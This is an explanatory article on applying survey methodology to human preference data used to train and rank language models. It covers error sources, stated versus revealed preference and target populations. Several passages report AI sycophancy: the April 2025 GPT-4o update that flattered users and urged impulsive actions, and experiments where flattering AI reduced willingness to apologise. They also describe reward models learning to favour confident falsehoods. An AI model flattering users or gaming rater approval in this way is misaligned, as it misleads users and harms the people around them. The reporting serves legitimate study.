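# Using survey methods to judge and correct human judgments as alignment targets

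## How human judgments become training targets, and how survey researchers classify error

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people want, and one of its main methods is to ask people. Developers show someone two answers a language model has written to the same question and record which one the person prefers, or they have people score how harmful a request is. They then train the model to produce more of what people favoured. Survey methodology, an older field with roots in opinion polling and official statistics, studies how answers to questions go wrong. The wrong people reply, the wording biases the result, or respondents who have no opinion give one anyway. These findings are relevant to AI training because survey respondents and the people who judge model answers do much the same task, reading something on a screen and picking an option.

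A *rater* is anyone whose judgment enters the data, such as a paid annotator, a survey participant, a visitor voting on a leaderboard, or a user pressing a thumbs-up button. *Preference data* are records of which answers raters chose or what scores they gave. The *target population* is the group of people whose judgments the data should represent. It is often much larger than the group of raters and different from it.

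### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human preferences to train a language model in three stages. First, raters compare pairs of answers. Developers then use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second network that takes a question and an answer and gives the answer a score predicting how much raters would like it. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages before criticising them.

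A developer might hire 400 raters and have each of them compare 50 pairs of answers, which produces 20,000 judgments. If four different raters judge each pair, the judgments cover 5,000 pairs, and each rater sees 1% of them.

To fit the reward model, the developer needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater picks A is

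$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Fitting adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of $-\log P$ over all 20,000 judgments. A choice to which the network had given 73% adds 0.31 to that sum, and a choice at 27% adds 1.31, so the largest additions come from confident predictions that were wrong. If three of the four raters chose A, and nothing else constrained the scores, the best-fitting gap would be the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

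However, other pairs do constrain the scores, because the reward model computes each score from the text. It can only learn features that recur across many of the 5,000 pairs, so one rater's mistake on one pair has little influence. But a preference that many raters share, such as one for longer answers, appears in many pairs, and the model learns to score longer answers higher.

The reward model then scores the language model's answers to new questions in place of the raters. The training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Some methods don't use a reward model. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes one in which the developer supplies a prompt with one preferred and one dispreferred answer, and the language model learns directly to make the preferred answer more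 probable and the other less probable.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a single score for all raters. A gap of zero between two scores can mean that every rater finds the answers equally good, or that half strongly favour A and half strongly favour B. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the pipeline assumes that each person has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining the choices of people who disagree recovers a true signal. They accept these assumptions as a fair approximation where one answer is plainly better, but doubt them for judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where a rater may be making up a view on the spot.

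### Ranking models, and what people still judge in 2026

Developers also use comparisons to evaluate models. On a public leaderboard, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. The operators can then fit the Bradley-Terry formula with one score per model instead of one per answer, and rank the models by score. Companies also run private comparisons. The AI company Anthropic had its scientists compare molecular biology hypotheses from its model Mythos 5 with those from its Opus-class models, without knowing which was which. The scientists preferred the Mythos hypotheses about 80% of the time, a lead of roughly 1.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale. Developers also use human votes to check automated judges, language models that grade other models' answers at low cost, by comparing the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on the same pairs. Even if no model is trained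 on the votes, a bias in them can put the wrong model on top or lead developers to approve a judge that has the same bias.

Developers now train models on human judgments alongside written specifications of good behaviour, the verdicts of AI judges, and tasks where a program can check the result. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the technical document that accompanies a release), Anthropic describes training toward the values in a written constitution and reports engaging crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google (2026) lists human-preference data alongside reinforcement learning data in a July training summary for Gemini, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* did for an older model. OpenAI counts material from "human trainers and researchers" among the sources for GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary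 of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company may also train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out, and it commissions data from experienced professionals. OpenAI does not separate judgments from the other things people supply, so outsiders cannot tell how large a part judgments play.

Human judgments are most needed where a program cannot check the answer. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists mathematical problems and word puzzles as one use of reinforcement learning. It lists creative writing as another, where objective measures are hard to define and human feedback may have to help supply the reward. AI judges can take over some of this work, but people still have to check whether they are right. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for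 survey researchers, note that synthetic answers contain no ground truth, so evaluation "becomes circular if humans are removed".

### Bias and variance

Survey researchers separate error that leans from error that scatters. The sociologist Matthew Salganik explains the difference with a thought experiment in Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework*, part of a textbook on social research. Imagine running the same survey 1,000 times. The *bias* is the distance between the average of the 1,000 results and the truth. The *variance* measures how widely the results spread around their own average. Together they make up the mean squared error, the average squared distance between a result and the truth:

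$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Mean squared error is the sum of variance and squared bias. Each result's error is its difference from the average result plus the average's difference from the truth. When we square that sum and average it over all results, the cross term is zero because the differences from the average cancel out.

Salganik warns against focusing only on bias. A method with a bias of 2 percentage points and a standard deviation of 2 has a mean squared error of 4 + 4 = 8, while an unbiased method with a standard deviation of 5 has a mean squared error of 25. In large preference datasets, the danger tends to be overlooking bias. Suppose 55% of the target population would choose the longer of two answers, but people who sign up as raters choose it 62% of the time. The bias is 7 points, which contributes 49 to the mean squared error. If the dataset's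 20,000 judgments were independent, their variance would be about 0.12. They are not independent, because 400 raters supply 50 each, but even if each rater's 50 judgments were identical, the variance would only reach about 6. Hiring another 400 raters from the same source would halve the variance but leave the squared bias at 49.

### Where each error enters

*Bit by Bit* retells the best-known case of this, a 1936 poll by the magazine *Literary Digest*. The magazine sent ballots to 10 million Americans, got 2.4 million back, and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won in a landslide. The magazine had taken its names mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, and during the Depression people with telephones and cars were richer than other voters and more likely to support Landon. Landon's supporters were also more likely to return the ballot. Sampling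 error, the one kind that a published margin of error usually covers, was zero because the magazine had written to everybody on its list.

Survey methodologists began building the total survey error framework in the 1940s, and it gives each of these failures its own name. One branch covers who answers, and the other covers whether the answers are right. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) adapted the framework to social media data in *TED-On* and stress that error at any step can be systematic or random. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) describes a similar extension to machine learning data. The framework applies to preference data roughly as follows.

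| Error | In a survey | In rating work |
|---|---|---|
| **Who answers** | | |
| Coverage | The list of people to draw from omits part of the target population | The recruiting platform has hardly any members over 70 |
| Sampling | Researchers question only some of the people on the list | The developer hires 400 members, and only four of them see any one pair |
| Nonresponse | People receive the questionnaire and do not answer | Members ignore the task, quit halfway or skip hard pairs |
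| Adjustment | Weights that should repair an imbalance introduce error of their own | The developer weights raters by age when education drives the difference |
| **Whether the answer is right** | | |
| Validity | The question misses the concept | "Which answer is better?" picks up charm when the developer wants accuracy |
| Measurement | A respondent cannot or will not answer truthfully | A rater misreads an answer or clicks without reading |
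| Processing | Staff make mistakes in coding or cleaning the answers | The developer discards ties, or records a faint preference as a full one |

In rating work, unlike in ordinary surveys, the developer selects items as well as people, a point that Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter add to their own version of this mapping. The 5,000 pairs come from a much larger stock of questions that users might ask. If the pairs include no medical questions, choosing raters carefully will not fill the gap.

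The idea of a right answer also shifts. When a survey researcher asks how many hours of television someone watched, the true value belongs to that person. In labelling, as Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, point out, it belongs to the item. They write the label that rater $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

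where $\mu_j$ is the item's true value and the other terms are errors. The item itself may mislead ($\beta_j$): in "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", the grammar leaves open which of the two can talk. The rater may have a stable tendency ($\rho_i$), such as lacking the medical knowledge to recognise a true claim about vitamin D. Or the moment may be at fault ($\sigma_{ijt}$), as when a tired rater rejects a statement about Venus that the same rater accepted earlier. Taking the average of four raters shrinks the rater and momentary errors, provided the four do not all lean the same way. It does nothing for $\beta_j$, which all four have in common.

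A single $\mu_j$ may not exist for preferences. Chew and colleagues extend the model so that each rater can have their own true value, and offer a diagnostic for choosing which version to use for a given task. They tested the model on a dataset in which several raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found evidence for every component. That task is more factual than choosing between two chatbot answers, so the result shows that the errors can be separated in principle, but not how large they are in preference data.

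### How a rater arrives at an answer

Measurement error can be broken down by where it arises in the process of answering. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, use a model from survey research that divides answering into four steps: comprehension, retrieval, integration and mapping. In this model, a rater goes through these steps to decide, for example, which of two answers about combining painkillers is more helpful.

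1. **Comprehension.** The rater works out what the question means. The developer may have meant "more accurate" by "helpful", and the rater may take it as "kinder".
2. **Retrieval.** The rater searches memory for what bears on the matter, here some knowledge of the drugs and the content of the answer they read first. Either may be missing.
3. **Integration.** The rater weighs it all up, perhaps a curt answer that is correct against a warm one with a mistake in it. This takes effort, and some raters settle for an answer that will pass, which survey researchers call satisficing.
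4. **Mapping.** The rater fits the verdict to the buttons. Someone who finds both answers equally dangerous has nowhere to put that opinion if the screen offers only A and B.

People also move backwards through the steps, since seeing the buttons can change how they read the question. The model is useful because the same data can have different causes. A two-two split among four raters might come from a vague instruction, which the developer should rewrite, or from ignorance of pharmacology, in which case rewriting will not help and the developer needs raters who know the subject.

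### Where rating departs from surveying

Eckman and colleagues argue more broadly that surveys and labelling both need accurate answers and the right mix of people, and that AI developers could use what survey researchers know about each. They present much of this as hypotheses. Their clearest direct evidence comes from an experiment in which raters labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Putting the two questions on separate screens raised the rate of both labels, and models trained on those labels did better on several measures. So at least one survey finding also applied to labelling and affected the trained model, though the experiment used tweets and not choices between chatbot answers.

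They also describe how survey research and model training differ. A survey researcher wants to estimate a population share, such as the proportion of American adults without health insurance, while someone training a model wants a function that gives good predictions for cases nobody has labelled. Whether the 20,000 judgments mirror the population across all the pairs therefore matters more than whether the four raters on a given pair do. Large projects typically collect about three labels per item, too few for any single item to reflect a population. The two fields also use the word "representative" differently. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter observe that survey researchers sample rare groups in proportion to their numbers, while machine learning researchers deliberately oversample rare cases so that the model learns to handle them.

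Raters repeat the same small task, often until they decide to stop, whereas survey respondents answer many different questions once each and finish when the questions run out. Boredom and practice therefore have more time to affect raters' judgments, and a few industrious raters can supply much of the data. Each rater in the example makes exactly 50 comparisons, but in many real projects the number varies.

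Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, whereas raters usually judge an object, such as a photograph, a product review or a news article. Eckman and colleagues make an exception for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which often asks for the rater's own opinion. Most RLHF feedback is of this kind, which makes collecting it more like running an opinion survey, the hardest kind of survey. Opinion questions are more sensitive to wording and context than factual ones, and Eckman and colleagues suspect that opinion labels also depend more on who the rater is. Labels are biased when willingness to do rating work correlates with the tendency to give a particular label. In their example, a keen cyclist volunteers to label photographs of cars blocking bike lanes and sees violations where others see none. Similarly, if the people who sign up to rate are less likely than the public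 to call a text toxic, a model trained on their labels will also call fewer texts toxic.

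## Choosing between what people say they want and what they do

Before recruiting raters, a developer has to decide what to record about them. Suppose someone wants a chatbot's comments on her business plan. The developer could ask her in a survey what good comments look like. It could show her two sets of comments on a stranger's plan and ask which is better. Or it could wait until she submits her own plan and record whether she presses thumbs up, keeps talking or comes back the next day. These records can conflict. She might say in the survey that comments should be honest, but choose the more polished set in the comparison and press thumbs up on flattering comments about her own plan.

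Economists distinguish *stated preference*, what people say they want when asked, from *revealed preference*, what an observer infers from choices that have consequences for the chooser. A paid rater who compares two sets of comments on a stranger's plan loses nothing by picking the worse one, so an economist would class the choice as stated preference, even though the rater is choosing instead of describing. AI researchers often call such choices "revealed", so when reading their work, it helps to check what the person choosing stood to lose by choosing badly.

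### General statements

When people are asked what they want from an AI, they tend to rate almost everything as important. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 participants in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with 21 language models. Before talking to any model, participants rated how important various attributes were to them on a scale from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90, factuality 89 and fluency 87. Of the seven attributes analyzed, only reflecting the participant's own values averaged much lower, at 54. These ratings don't show how much fluency a participant would give up for one more correct fact, and developers have to make thousands of such trade-offs when they train a model.

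General statements also name abstract qualities, while the answers on the screen differ in concrete ways. The participants went on to score 29,347 responses, usually four to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues found that length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not covered, were at least as strongly associated with the scores as text measures built to match the seven attributes. Nor did participants who put an attribute high on their list favour responses that did well on the text measure for it. They did favour responses from models that *other* participants perceived as strong on it. So the stated priorities meant something, but they corresponded to an impression that readers form and that a simple count of words or facts fails to capture. (The perceptions are averages for a whole model, so some of the match could come from general quality.)

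Concrete requests were more informative. Participants who asked for shorter answers after a conversation gave length less weight in their scores, even when the request came from an earlier conversation. Those who asked for longer answers gave it more. Developers who want to know people's preferences about length should therefore ask about it specifically, soon after people have read an answer. Open questions asked in advance get less considered replies. PRISM also invited participants to write instructions for an ideal AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that these replies averaged 40 words and treats them as "top of mind" preferences, influenced by what respondents had recently seen in the media.

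People can also be wrong about what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) studied when people want an AI to offer help with drafting by having 50 participants make 750 comparisons between described situations. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had a correlation of about zero with their choices, while the effort of composing the text had a correlation of 0.6. A system designed from the self-reports predicted 57.7% of choices, and one designed from the choices predicted 61.3%. However, no participant had a real email to write, so the experiment compares two ways of asking people about hypothetical situations.

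### Choices that cost nothing

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) cites a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson as an early case for making behaviour the object of study. Economists cannot always follow that advice, because some of the things they must value, such as a cleaner river or the return of wolves to a national park, are not bought and sold. They ask people what they would pay instead. The gap between what people say they would pay and what they would really pay is called *hypothetical bias*.

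Researchers measure the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay by asking one group about a good and offering it to another group for real purchase. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about 3, so someone who says they would pay $30 would actually pay about $10. Loomis (2014), in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, reports that a later analysis of 28 studies found a median factor of only 1.35, largely because it left out studies asking how much money people would accept to give something up. Real payments may also understate value, because many studies use donations, and people may donate less than a thing is worth to them in the hope that others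 will cover the rest. Stated values can also be too low. In one study, deer and elk hunters understated the value of a licence by about half, perhaps because they suspected that a high answer would raise the fee.

Rating work has no prices, so none of these multipliers carries over. The cause, that the chooser does not bear the consequences of the choice, may still carry over. Someone who uses an AI answer spends time reading it and, if it is wrong, faces whatever follows from acting on it. A rater spends a little time reading the answer and never has to act on it.

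In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) show a clear difference between what people say they want and what they choose. They gave 71 crowd workers pairs of ChatGPT answers about events too recent for the model to know of, and told them that one answer in each pair was false. One answer admitted ignorance, and the other confidently gave false information. The workers chose the false answer in 69.6% of 355 choices. Yet they rated the importance of getting only accurate information at 4.1 out of 5, against 3.2 for getting information even if it is incorrect. People who are only comparing two texts may well find a fluent paragraph more satisfying, but they would have reason to choose differently if they had to rely on it. A reward model fitted to these choices would learn to score false answers above admissions of ignorance.

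### Remedies for hypothetical bias

Economists have tried to repair the bias both before people answer and afterwards. Loomis reviews the main methods.

- **Consequences.** Researchers tell respondents, truthfully, that the result will influence a decision that affects them. In a Massachusetts town, 50.7% of respondents to such a survey supported a property tax for open space and historic preservation, and 53.5% then voted for it.
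- **Reminders and oaths.** In a "cheap talk" script, researchers explain that people tend to overstate what they would pay and ask respondents to answer as if the money were real. Across eight estimates the script eliminated the bias in three, reduced it in three, did nothing in one and overcorrected in one. Other researchers have respondents sign an oath to tell the truth, which removed the bias in a test with students.
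- **Certainty follow-ups.** After a "yes", respondents say how sure they are on a scale from 1 to 10, and researchers count unsure answers, often those below 7, as "no". This eliminated the bias in six of ten estimates, reduced it in two and overcorrected in two.

The counts are small and come from different goods and settings, so they don't establish which method is best. One of the analyses Loomis covers found a significant effect for certainty follow-ups and none for cheap talk. *Choice experiments*, in which people pick among described alternatives, resemble rating work more than payment questions do. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, examined 56 articles that tested remedies in that format. They concluded that the remedies work overall, with some variation, and recommended that every choice experiment use at least one. Few choice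 experiments do much about the problem, and of the thousands of publications on them, only 2.7% even mention hypothetical bias or external validity in the title, abstract or keywords.

Most of these methods have a plausible equivalent in rating. A developer could let raters bring questions they need answered and have them use the answer they pick, or ask them to choose as though they were about to act on the text. Haghani and colleagues list reminding respondents of their budget and of the option to buy nothing. For a rater, the budget would be reading time, and the option to buy nothing would be a "neither" button.

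Certainty follow-ups need more adaptation. A payment survey can count an unsure "yes" as a "no", but an unsure vote for answer A is no reason to record a vote for B. A developer could count it as half a vote for each. When three of four raters chose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores was about 1.1. If two of those three were unsure, A and B would each have one full vote and two halves, and the gap would fall to zero. That change is probably too large, since a hesitant choice still carries some information. Counting each unsure vote as 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B would keep some of that information.

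In a second version of their experiment, with 80 new workers, Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues added a small penalty to the rating task. After each choice, workers had to say whether a sentence in the chosen answer was true, and a wrong reply meant a 30-second wait. Workers still chose the false answer 68% of the time, although they rated the importance of accuracy at 4.8 out of 5. The penalty was a weak incentive, because the workers already knew which answer was false, and 85% of those who chose it answered the question correctly and so avoided the wait.

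In another pair of experiments, workers chose between a plain answer and the same answer with its false statements crossed out. They chose the plain version 60% of the time without the wait and 51% with it. We would expect such a drop if consequences matter, but it comes from separate groups of 74 and 75 people making five choices each. The workers' stated views also favoured the markings only slightly, so the gap between what workers said and what they chose is smaller here than in the pair of experiments about invented facts.

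### An experiment with real stakes

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked whether a person should tell an AI agent what to choose on their behalf by writing instructions or by letting it see their past choices. Money depended on both the instructions and the choices.

The 267 subjects, all U.S. adults, first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. Then, with those choices still in view, they had at least 60 seconds to write a free-form prompt describing how they like to choose. Later they made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. For each subject, the experimenters set up two agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, gave one the first 13 choices and the other the prompt, and had both predict the later choices. To determine the bonus, a computer randomly drew one decision from the subject's own later choices or from those an agent had made for the subject,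 and played out the chosen lottery. A careless choice or a vague prompt could therefore cost the subject money.

The agent given the subject's choices predicted 74% of later choices, and the agent given the prompt predicted 71%. An agent with no information about the subject predicted 65%, so the choices added nine points and the prompt added six. Two choices from the harder problems were enough for an agent to match the one given the prompt. Two choices from easy problems, where most people choose alike, brought an agent only to 68%.

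The subjects' prompts did worse because, although their preferences could be put into words, they had trouble doing so. Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt for each subject from the same 13 choices and under the same instructions. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, against 239 for the subjects' own, and an agent using Claude's prompts reached 73% accuracy, statistically indistinguishable from an agent given the choices themselves. The trouble was worst for subjects whose choices departed from expected utility theory. For example, someone may prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second problem is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the theory the preference should not flip. For each such reversal a subject showed, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points with the subject's prompt and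 2.6 with the choices.

Choices worked better for 46% of subjects and prompts for 28%, with ties for the rest. When asked to pick one agent to act for them, 56% of the subjects for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance (p = 0.133). Letting users decide between writing instructions and sharing a history would therefore not reliably get them the better agent.

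The main results held when the experimenters replaced Claude with GPT-5.4. But they depend on how the agents were scored, which was by how well they predicted later choices of the same kind from the same session. If a subject misreads a certain type of lottery in both rounds, copying the mistake counts as a correct prediction, and avoiding it by following the subject's written goal counts as an error. The experiment therefore shows that choices predict later choices better than prompts do, but it cannot show that an agent trained on choices serves people better. Ellis and Huang note that a person's true preference may be unclear where statements and choices diverge.

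People's preferences are also easier to learn from their choices between lotteries than from their choices between chatbot answers, because a lottery has only a few prizes and probabilities, while two answers can differ in many ways. In the PRISM data, where participants had a median of six conversations, Chen and colleagues could estimate individual weights only poorly. Personal information improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what all participants had in common improved it by 1.11 points.

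### When behaviour misleads

The remedies for hypothetical bias all push answers toward what people do when their choices have real consequences, which makes sense only if behaviour is a better guide than what people say. OpenAI acted on that assumption in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users to excess. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April.

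Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so OpenAI thought it had probably amplified the shift. The clicks also come only from users who choose to give feedback.

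The decision to launch is a clearer case of misplaced trust in behaviour. OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version, and compared thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users seemed to like it, but some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and no evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the model. The three measures were not independent, since a user who enjoys flattery can raise all of them at once.

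*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in controlled experiments. In the first, 804 participants read about a quarrel, imagined themselves as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read an AI response that either backed that person or did not. In the second, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their conduct as either justified or unjustified. All participants then answered questions, mostly on seven-point scales.

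| Sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic AI | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

Participants thus rated the AI more highly when it left them less willing to repair a relationship. The live experiment compared the flattering model with one told to find fault, so the differences reflect the effects of both flattery and criticism, and would probably have been smaller with a neutral model as the comparison. The study also measured whether participants said they would use the AI again, not whether they did. Still, the result shows a gap in all data collected from users, because the other person in the quarrel suffers much of the harm from a missing apology but never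 rates the AI's answer.

Social media companies have relied on behaviour for longer, and researchers have compared the resulting feeds with what users say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter in February 2023 with 806 users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking, which predicts actions such as replying or lingering, would have shown, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then went through the tweets in shuffled order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

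The ranking by predicted engagement did slightly better than chronological order overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but worse on political tweets, by 0.18. The political tweets it selected also had much angrier authors, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that this ranking keeps people on the platform longer. Behaviour was a tolerable guide to what people say they want, except on subjects where anger holds their attention.

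To test whether ranking by stated preference would have been better, Milli and colleagues simulated it by picking, from the same tweets, the ten that each user said they most wanted. Anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because tweets from the user's political opponents disappeared, along with hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The pool held only about twenty tweets per user, half of them chosen for engagement, so a platform with more to choose from might do better. Even so, what people say on reflection has its own biases.

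### One action, several motives

Behaviour misleads because the same action can come from different states of mind. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call inferring the state of mind from the action an *inversion problem*. They imagine a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner keeps crisps in small bags to limit how many they eat. The pantry detects that the crisps disappear quickly and orders larger bags. It accurately predicts what the owner will eat but leaves the owner worse off, because the owner didn't want to eat more.

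Chatbot data have the same structure. A user may return the next day because yesterday's advice worked, because it failed and she has to ask again, or because the chatbot is pleasant company. Suppose 60% of readers give a blunt answer a thumbs-up, all because they found it useful. A flattering answer also gets a thumbs-up from 60% of readers, 40% because they found it useful and 20% because they enjoyed the praise. The click data for the two answers are identical. Increasing the sample from a thousand readers to a million would make the 60% estimate very precise, but it would not help distinguish readers who found the answer useful from those who enjoyed the praise.

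To separate the motives, a developer needs information beyond the clicks themselves, or a theory of what leads people to click. For example, people click on search results near the top partly because of their position, and once researchers had measured this effect with eye-tracking, engineers could allow for it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also suggest comparing actions that take different amounts of thought, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end. When people click on articles they don't finish, impulse probably explains some of the clicks.

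They tend to favor what people want on reflection, and they cite an audit of Facebook in support. Its feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, although users said in a survey that they valued those posts just as much. The Twitter audit points the other way on politics, because users' deliberate answers screened out posts from the other side. A developer who prefers reflective answers is making a judgment about which wishes should count that can't be derived from the data.

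### Matching the record to the target

General statements suit questions that people can settle in advance, such as whether a model should admit ignorance, where a choice made in the moment would undermine their decision. The crowd workers who chose invented facts clearly said, when asked, that they wanted accuracy, and a developer has good reason to hold the model to that. Choices in a rating interface suit qualities that are visible on the page but hard to describe, such as tone or when detail becomes clutter. Behaviour in use is most trustworthy when the user soon finds out whether the answer worked and suffers the consequences if it did not. Someone who runs suggested code and keeps it has tested it in a way that no rater would, but someone who feels better after relationship advice has tested that advice much less.

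Stated preferences and past choices can make up for each other's weaknesses if each is used for a different purpose. For instance, statements can set limits, and choices can rank the options within them. A developer could remove every comparison in which the preferred answer is false and train on the rest. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues propose a check of this kind, in which a language model verifies the preferred answer before it is used in training. They also consider secretly testing users and trusting only those who pick true answers, but acknowledge that this raises a problem of consent. Giving a model both kinds of evidence without separate roles is riskier. Ellis and Huang found that when a subject's prompt and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%, so the developer's choice of model affected how often stated preferences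 overrode past choices.

The other arrangement uses a small survey to interpret a large record of behaviour, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan recommend. Say a developer has a million thumbs-up clicks. It contacts 2,000 of the users a week later and asks whether the answer turned out to be good. If 85% of those who asked about software say yes, but only 55% of those who asked about a quarrel do, a thumbs-up on advice about quarrels is weaker evidence and should count for less in training. The developer needs survey answers for only a sample of each type of question and user, not for every click.

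The timing and wording of that survey matter a lot. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who had just talked to the flattering model rated its responses as better, so asking about satisfaction at the end of a chat would repeat the error the survey is meant to catch. Asking a week later about what happened, such as whether the two people are speaking again, is more likely to catch it. The developer also has to repeat the survey as the model changes, because the 55% comes from answers that the old model wrote. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up clicks may find ways of earning them that the old one seldom used.

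## Deciding whose judgments count and who is missing from the data

A developer who surveys 2,000 users one week after their chats has chosen users as the target population, the group whose judgments count. If a user asked for advice about a quarrel, the survey won't include the other person in it, or anyone who has never used the chatbot. The target population could instead be everyone the model's answers affect, the adult public of a country, or people who know the subject.

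The choice can change the result a great deal. For example, people might ask a chatbot for jokes about a religious minority that makes up 2% of its users. If 20% of the minority and 70% of the other users think the chatbot should write the jokes, the average over all users is 69%. A developer who gives the minority half the total weight, because its members bear most of the harm, gets 45%. Perfect data on every user would not help to choose between these figures, since each is the correct average for a different way of weighting people. The developer has to make a value judgment about how much weight each group's wishes should carry.

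Eckman and colleagues ask whether the population should be the people who use a model or the people it affects, and leave the answer to later work. Even "users" needs a definition. If a developer simply averages feedback clicks, a user who clicks 500 times counts 500 times as much as a user who clicks once.

### When missing people bias the result

Once the developer has named a target population, parts of it can still go missing, because the recruiting list omits them, because the developer takes whoever signs up (an opt-in sample) instead of drawing names at random, or because people don't reply. The effect on an average has the same form in each case:

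$$\text{bias} = \text{share missing} \times (\text{average of those present} - \text{average of those missing})$$

Suppose a rating platform has no members over 70, who make up 12% of the target population. If 60% of younger people prefer the shorter of two answers and 50% of older people do, the platform's estimate is too high by 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 percentage points. If both groups prefer it equally often, the bias is zero, however many people are missing. So a gap in the data biases the estimate only if taking part is correlated with the answer. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a survey on health insurance handed out in doctors' waiting rooms, where insured people are more likely both to receive the form and to answer yes.

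Random selection breaks that correlation because chance decides who gets an invitation, but nonresponse can bring it back. The US Census Bureau picks addresses at random for its Household Pulse Survey, yet *Reasons for COVID-19 Non-Vaccination from 2021 to 2023* gives response rates of 6.4% for January 2021 and 7.4% for that spring. A low response rate alone doesn't show that a result is wrong, but if the people who reply differ from those who don't, nearly all of that difference becomes bias. With 93% of people missing, a difference of 5 points produces a bias of 4.7 points.

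### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng shows in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), with a few lines of algebra, that the error of an average depends on exactly three quantities, one of which is that correlation.

For each user in a population of $N$, let $G$ be 1 if the user would give an answer a thumbs-up and 0 if they would give it a thumbs-down. Let $R$ be 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not, and let $f$ be the share of users who click. A bar means an average over all $N$ users.

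1. The average in the data is the number of thumbs-up clicks divided by the number of clicks. Dividing both by $N$ turns this into $\overline{RG}/f$.
2. The true average is $\overline{G}$, so the error is $(\overline{RG} - f\,\overline{G})/f$.
3. The top of that fraction is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the covariance of $R$ and $G$. A covariance equals the correlation $\rho$ times the two standard deviations. For $R$, which is always 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Call the other one $\sigma$.
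4. Putting these in and dividing by $f$ gives

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

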